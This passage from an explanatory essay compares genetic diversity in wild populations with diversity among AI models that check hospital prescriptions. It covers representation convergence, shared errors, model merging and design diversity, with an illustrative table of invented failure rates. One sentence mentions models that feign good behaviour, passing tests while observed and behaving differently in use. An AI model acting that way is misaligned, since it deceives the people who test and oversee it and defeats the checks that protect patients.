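or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.4 with a τ of 0.3 becomes 0.14. After this correction, one measure of overall similarity was much less closely related to the language models' ability, with the correlation falling from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, and they regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

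Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement is very detailed. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of photographs and captions, so a photograph of a car might have no close match, and both models would match it to any other vehicle. The vision and language models that Koepke and colleagues tested had an agreement score of 0.135 on those pairs, but only 0.008 when the search covered 15 million pairs. The models agreed on broad categories but organised the details differently. Recent language models also no longer showed the clear upward trend.

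Two further papers qualify these criticisms. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours are a much narrower circle among millions of items than among a thousand. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They linked all the items into the shortest possible network and checked which links two models shared. More capable models agreed more on the links, but they agreed much less on the links' lengths.

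Most of this dispute is about how vision models compare with language models, but the hospital's two models both work with text. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same kind remained stable in the larger collections, so the hospital has little reason to expect its language models to differ. Their criticism might be a reason to try a checker that uses another source of information, such as photographs of the tablets.

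The hypothesis also doesn't settle whether models make the same mistakes. If they converge on reality, they will share more right answers, and their few remaining errors could still be independent. But they may instead converge on what people have written about reality and share the errors in that writing, such as an outdated dose that appears on thousands of pages. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related objection that similar structures inside two networks are not enough to establish that both represent the same reality. None of these measures counts wrong answers. Two models could both place a drug next to the same related drugs and still give different doses for it, so the surveys of shared wrong answers are better evidence about joint failure.

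### Copies, mating, tests and extinction

Models and animals also differ in ways that have nothing to do with convergence.

| | Animals in a wild population | AI models in use |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Almost every animal is genetically unique | A few models run as millions of identical copies |
| Inheritance | Offspring mix the genes of two parents | Most models descend from one base model |
| Testing | Biologists rarely know which variants affect survival | Developers can test a model on thousands of cases |
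| Outcome of concern | Extinction, which happens once | Shared errors, which can happen every day |

A popular model is more like a crop that farmers grow from cuttings than like a wild species. A fault affects all of the model's users at once, but so does a correction. Seed companies took until 1972 to replace Texas cytoplasm, while an AI developer can replace a faulty model everywhere as soon as it has a better one. Effective population size also has no useful counterpart for AI, because there are so few distinct models. Heterozygosity falls at a predictable rate because chance operates on many gene copies, but the variety of AI models depends on the decisions of a handful of companies, and no formula gives the rate at which it will shrink.

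Because animals mate, a few newcomers can change a whole population. The six male possums that managers brought to Mount Buller could pass useful variants to later generations there. But adding a sixth model to the hospital's five doesn't change the original five, and the sixth helps only if the hospital uses its answers well. The closest thing to mating is model merging, in which a developer combines the weights of separately trained networks with the same design. Reordering the hidden units helps because it lets the developer line up units that do similar work. Merging can combine some of the networks' abilities, but if the merged model replaces the two it came from, the hospital has one fewer model.

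Testing is the hospital's greatest advantage over a conservationist. Kardos and colleagues object to managing selected genes because biologists seldom know enough to choose the right ones. That objection is much weaker for AI models, since the hospital can give two models the same prescriptions and count how often both fail, whereas most conservationists have to rely on indirect measures. However, Dung and Mai's table includes models that feign good behaviour. Unlike a gene, such a model might pass the tests because it is being observed, then behave differently in use.

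Shared errors are also easier to study than extinctions, because a large test can produce hundreds of them in an afternoon. But natural selection makes lethal variants rarer as the animals that carry them die, whereas a model that repeats another's mistakes may stay in use until somebody notices. Models also have no direct equivalent of mutational meltdown, since a wrong answer doesn't reduce the number of copies of the model or make its next answer worse. Errors could build up in a similar way if developers trained new models on them, but developers can interrupt this by changing the data.

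### Variety as protection against the unknown

The geneticists' best reply to Teixeira and Huber is that nobody can predict which variants a population will need. Kardos and colleagues therefore want managers to conserve variation across the whole genome, including variants that are neutral now. Similarly, the hospital can't test its models on drugs that don't exist yet, so it could choose models that differ in as many respects as possible and hope that at least one handles a new drug correctly.

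Diversity among models can protect against unforeseen conditions only if models that differ broadly today would fail differently under those conditions. In a small population, genetic drift removes unidentified useful variants along with neutral ones, so a population that has kept its neutral diversity has probably kept many useful variants too. For models, something other than drift would have to link general differences to useful ones.

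There is some evidence that models with very different designs and training can make different errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared the texts that different models misclassified. For each pair of models, it divided the number of texts that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. Among decoders, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, this overlap averaged 0.52 in one task. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that doesn't generate text, had an overlap with the decoders of only 0.24 in one task and 0.27 in another.

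But a low overlap, like a low ρ, can mislead because it may mean only that one model is much worse than the other. Tieman and Markou's results separately support a link, since IGP diversity on open-ended prompts weakly predicted shared errors on unrelated benchmarks.

Some broad differences are more likely to protect against correlated failure than others. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's theory to image models given degraded pictures. It draws on the theory for three conditions for useful variety: the design decisions should be logically unrelated, their failures should have different causes, and no option should be better than the others. A language model and an ordinary program with a table of maximum doses largely meet the first two, since a web page that misled the model would not affect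 the program. Two language models from different companies may meet neither. The third condition rarely holds, so adding variety usually means including a weaker option.

The argument against relying on broad variety is that unforeseen conditions may expose what the models have in common. If a new drug reaches the market after all the models have finished training, their training data won't cover it, however different their designs. American corn in 1970 had several sources of variety, but race T attacked the cytoplasm that most of the crop shared. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, programs failed together somewhat more on edge cases than on ordinary tests, which suggests models may be least independent when conditions are unusual.

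Natural selection gives animal populations another advantage over groups of models. If one animal in five can resist a new disease, it survives and breeds without anybody knowing which gene protected it. But a majority vote will overrule the one model in five that gives the right dose of a new drug. The variety helps only if a hospital treats the disagreement as a warning and asks a pharmacist.

Even with a good rule for disagreements, the value of broad variety depends on how often new conditions arise. Suppose the hospital must choose between two checkers, which fail together with its drafting model at the following invented rates.

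| | Familiar prescriptions | New kinds of prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Checker with the best test results | 0.5% | 40% |
| Checker that differs more broadly | 1% | 20% |

If 1% of prescriptions are of a new kind, the checker with the best test results is safer than the broadly different one, with joint failures on about 0.9% of all prescriptions compared with 1.2%. If 5% are of a new kind, the broadly different checker is safer, with joint failures on about 2% compared with 2.5%. The two are equally safe when about 2.4% of prescriptions are of a new kind.

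Nobody has the figures in the last column. Researchers could estimate them by recording how much a group of models differ in design, training and past errors, and then testing the models on material that appeared only after their training ended, such as newly approved drugs. If the broadly different pairs failed together less often on that material than pairs chosen for their test results, the geneticists' argument would apply to models too. Until this is done, broad difference is a sensible way to choose between checkers that do equally well in tests, but a weak reason to accept one that does worse.
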